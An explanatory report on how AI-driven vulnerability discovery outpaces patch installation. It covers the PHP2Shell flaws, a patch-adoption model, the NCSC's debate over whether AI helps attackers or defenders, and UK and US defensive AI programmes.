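Software makers have released fixes at record rates since the summer. Richard Horne's figure of more than a thousand Linux kernel fixes in a month is over three times the roughly 300 vulnerabilities a month that the kernel project published in 2024. But since early that year the project has labelled almost any bug fix with a possible effect on security as a vulnerability, so most of the thousand are probably minor. Many affect only unusual configurations.

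A surge of fixes also doesn't show how many flaws remain. Fixes leave attackers with fewer flaws to find only if developers introduce new ones more slowly than they fix old ones. A better sign of progress would be repeated searches of the same program finding fewer and fewer serious flaws.

Defenders are now limited by how quickly people can check and fix flaws. In the British trial, AI agents produced possible flaws far faster than anyone could check them, and poorly planned searches left security teams with many doubtful reports. One team used six AI agents in sequence, each challenging the one before, and a person still verified the results. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre concluded that "Finding isn't the same as fixing". The problem is likely to be worse for a free program with two volunteer maintainers, who may receive hundreds of AI-generated reports and have no security team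 to sort them.

### From a published fix to an installed one

The PHP2Shell flaws show what can happen after a fix comes out. PHP is a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers released urgent fixes for the flaws, which had existed for years before researchers found them with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Government websites go dark after AI-discovered flaw sparks security scramble* (2026). An attacker could use the flaws to take over a server without a password.

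Website operators had to update immediately or disconnect. The Dutch, French, Danish and Finnish governments took sites offline as hackers began exploiting the flaws, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Govt Websites Go Dark After AI-Discovered Flaw Sparks Security Scramble* (2026). *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that these shutdowns were precautions and don't prove that anyone had hacked the sites. But *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports that within a week, attackers it describes as linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls, hit targets in four countries and broken into a network linked to the US government.

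PHP2Shell was unusually serious, but short gaps between a fix and an attack were becoming normal before 2026. Google's Mandiant found that the average time from fix to first known attack, for flaws that attackers went on to exploit, fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023.

Organisations install fixes much more slowly. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches estimated that they took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws on a US government list of flaws known to be under attack, and that around 8% were still open after a year. Organisations have strong reasons to fix the listed flaws quickly, so they probably take longer with others. The NCSC's latest annual review found that even state-linked hackers often got in because the victim had not installed an available fix (Martin).

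British officials now expect organisations to fix serious flaws much faster. The Cyber Essentials scheme allows 14 days to install fixes. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that on 1 December 2026, after AI models beat the Zero Energy range, the NCSC advised organisations to patch in hours and expose less to the internet.

### A worked example

Suppose a software maker gets a restricted model on day 0, finds a serious flaw on day 30 and releases a fix on day 60. Suppose also that every 55 days after the release, half of the organisations still unprotected install the fix. The 55-day figure matches Verizon's estimate for the first half of organisations. The share that has installed the fix *t* days after its release is then 1 − 0.5^(*t*/55).

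The table shows how many organisations are protected when low-skilled actors get a comparable model. The last column shows the result if organisations work about four times as fast. The dates for finding and fixing the flaw are invented.

| Head start | Real-world comparison | Protected, if half install within 55 days | Protected, if half install within 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | From Mythos Preview to the public release of Fable 5 | 0% | 0% |
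| 4 months | Short end of AISI's estimate for open models | 53% | 95% |
| 5 months | Roughly from Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3 | 68% | 99% |
| 7 months | Long end of AISI's estimate | 85% | Almost all |

Protecting 95% of organisations would take a head start of almost ten months at the slower installation speed, but four months with faster installation. Faster installation would therefore protect as many organisations as restricting the model for about six more months, without delaying access to it for that time.

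The formula underestimates how many organisations will still be unprotected after a year. It predicts 1%, whereas Verizon found about 8%. Low-skilled actors mostly look for these organisations.

The larger problem is that the fix reveals the flaw, so attackers can start work on day 60 without the restricted model. Five days later, only 6% of organisations would have installed the fix at the slower speed, or 22% at the faster one.

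So a head start mainly protects defenders while they look for flaws and write fixes in private. Once a fix is published, defenders have only days to install it before attackers can exploit the flaw. Attackers exploit only a small share of published flaws, which limits the damage, but AI may raise that share by making exploits easier to write.

### The disagreement within the NCSC's publications

The NCSC's publications give different impressions of who benefits from AI. In a September 2026 blog post, Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, argued that for now attackers can use AI much more freely than defenders. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) sets out his two main reasons.

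Attackers can tell whether an exploit worked, and an AI agent can keep trying until it does. A defender who changes a firewall rule often can't tell whether the change stopped anything.

Chismon's other reason is that mistakes hurt defenders more than attackers. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, but defenders work on live systems, where a bad patch can cut off a company's remote access or stop its business as effectively as a hacker would. A person therefore has to weigh each action and answer for it, which removes much of the speed that makes AI useful.

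Six weeks later, the annual review was more hopeful, saying that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders" because they own or run the network. They can monitor it, change it and decide what counts as normal behaviour, while an intruder has to explore an unfamiliar system without setting off an alarm. The NCSC added that this advantage "is not a given" and depends on investment and careful adoption (Martin). According to Futurescot, the NCSC had warned in July that frontier AI could shift the balance towards attackers.

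Most of the disagreement is about timing. Chismon described what defenders can safely automate today, and the annual review described an advantage they could have if they prepare. Chismon also thinks defenders should start now with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat reports, and judge riskier uses partly by how far a mistake would spread and whether they could reverse it.

Chismon's view seems the better guide to attacks by beginners over the next year or two. A bank that knows every machine on its network has the advantages the annual review lists. A small firm also owns its network but has no security staff to watch it, and beginners are much more likely to break into it than into the bank.

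His argument also helps explain why AI, including the restricted models, has sped up finding flaws more than installing fixes, which was already the slower step. Defenders can search for flaws in a copy of their own code, where they can test whether a flaw is real and a mistake harms nobody. They install fixes on live systems, where they can't test in the same way and a mistake can cause harm.

### What Britain and the United States are doing with the time

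Project DROMOS, the British government's search of its own systems, has produced the clearest results. Its first month-long trial yielded 407 findings and cost £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 per finding, not counting staff costs. Some were already known and covered by other protections. Participants fixed all the critical ones and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

By December, two trials had covered 548 code repositories and produced 1,352 findings across 18 departments, according to *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* (Chapman, 2026). The government again said it had fixed every critical flaw, and it is spending another £24 million to extend the work. At the first trial's token cost, £24 million would pay for the tokens in more than 1,800 similar trials, so most of the money is presumably for people, harder systems and repairs.

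These results are encouraging but hard to interpret. The government hasn't said how many of the 1,352 findings were serious or which departments they came from. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reported that the trials had helped find and fix more than a thousand "potential" vulnerabilities, many of which may have been harmless. In late November, a cyberattack that may have involved AI affected the Department for Work and Pensions, and officials took systems offline as a precaution. Without a breakdown by department, outsiders can't tell whether DROMOS had examined those systems.

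The government is also setting up two larger programmes. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) sets out their budgets. The National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre will use AI to look for vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. Cyber Shield will use AI agents to defend networks. The NCSC will supply the platform and threat intelligence, and companies and open-source developers will build the agents.

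When the NCSC announced Cyber Shield in July, it wanted agents to find and fix weaknesses across government and critical infrastructure, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. Computer Weekly describes a plan for "red" agents to identify weaknesses and "blue" agents to defend against them, possibly without a person involved. By November the NCSC had limited the first phase to detecting and blocking attacks. Starting there is sensible given Chismon's warning, but people will still have to do the slow work of installing fixes.

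The American equivalent of the NERV Centre is the clearinghouse that President Trump ordered in June, which the Treasury leads and companies join voluntarily. According to Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog, the clearinghouse is meant to coordinate searches so that they don't conflict, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which fixes to prioritise and how to distribute them. If twenty companies scan the same free program, the clearinghouse could send its maintainers one checked report instead of many overlapping ones. It would also hold a list of serious unfixed flaws, which would be extremely valuable to anyone who stole it.

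| Programme | Money | Results by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Project DROMOS | £13,000 in tokens for the first trial; £24 million for the extension | 1,352 findings; all critical flaws fixed |
| NERV Centre | £70 million | None announced |
| Cyber Shield | £60 million, including £25 million for British companies | None announced |
| US clearinghouse | Not given | None announced |

The British announcement gave no date for deploying the tools and didn't say how far they would act without human oversight (Stan, 2026, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*). *UK’s £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem* (Galbraith, 2026) argues that success will depend on execution as well as technology. The NERV Centre could find a flaw in a water company's network in an afternoon, but the company would still need someone to fix it. If open models match GPT-6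 Astra by spring 2027, as recent lags suggest, the two larger programmes may have little running by then.

### The costs of haste

Organisations have good reasons not to install every fix immediately. In January 2018 companies rushed out fixes for Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in computer processors, after news of the flaws leaked early. Microsoft paused its update for some machines because it stopped them from starting, and Intel told customers to stop installing its fix because it was making computers restart unexpectedly.

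Automatic updates can spread a mistake quickly. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The update changed the software's threat-detection data rather than fixing a vulnerability, but patching within hours would require sending out fixes the same way, with almost no time to test them first.

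Installing more fixes causes more outages, even if each fix is as reliable as before. If every fix has a 0.5% chance of breaking something important, an organisation that installs 20 a month has about a 10% chance of at least one breakdown that month. At 100 a month, the chance is 39%.

Organisations usually compromise by installing an update on a few machines, waiting a day or two and then installing it on the rest. That was easy to justify when attackers took two months to exploit a flaw, but it is much harder when they take less than a week. An organisation can instead update only its internet-facing systems urgently and test updates for the rest more carefully. If it follows the NCSC's advice to expose fewer systems, fewer will need urgent updates.

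### Systems with no fix to install

A head start helps defenders least when their systems no longer receive fixes. Microsoft ended regular support for Windows 10 in October 2025, when hundreds of millions of computers still ran it. Some factory machines and hospital scanners depend on even older software, and their owners may have to wait for the manufacturer to approve any change.

Searching for flaws can make systems that no longer receive updates less safe. Old and new versions of a program often share code, so a fix for the new version can reveal a flaw in the old one that nobody will repair. Each flaw that a vetted defender finds and fixes may then give attackers another way into machines still running the old version.

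Owners don't need a frontier model to disconnect such equipment from the internet, isolate it from the rest of the network or replace it. Horne blamed organisations for keeping unsupported systems to save money, which he called "doing tech on the cheap". The British government plans to consult on whether to make technology companies liable for breaches caused by insecure products (Martin). Liability could encourage manufacturers to support future products for longer, but it would probably come too late for equipment already in use.
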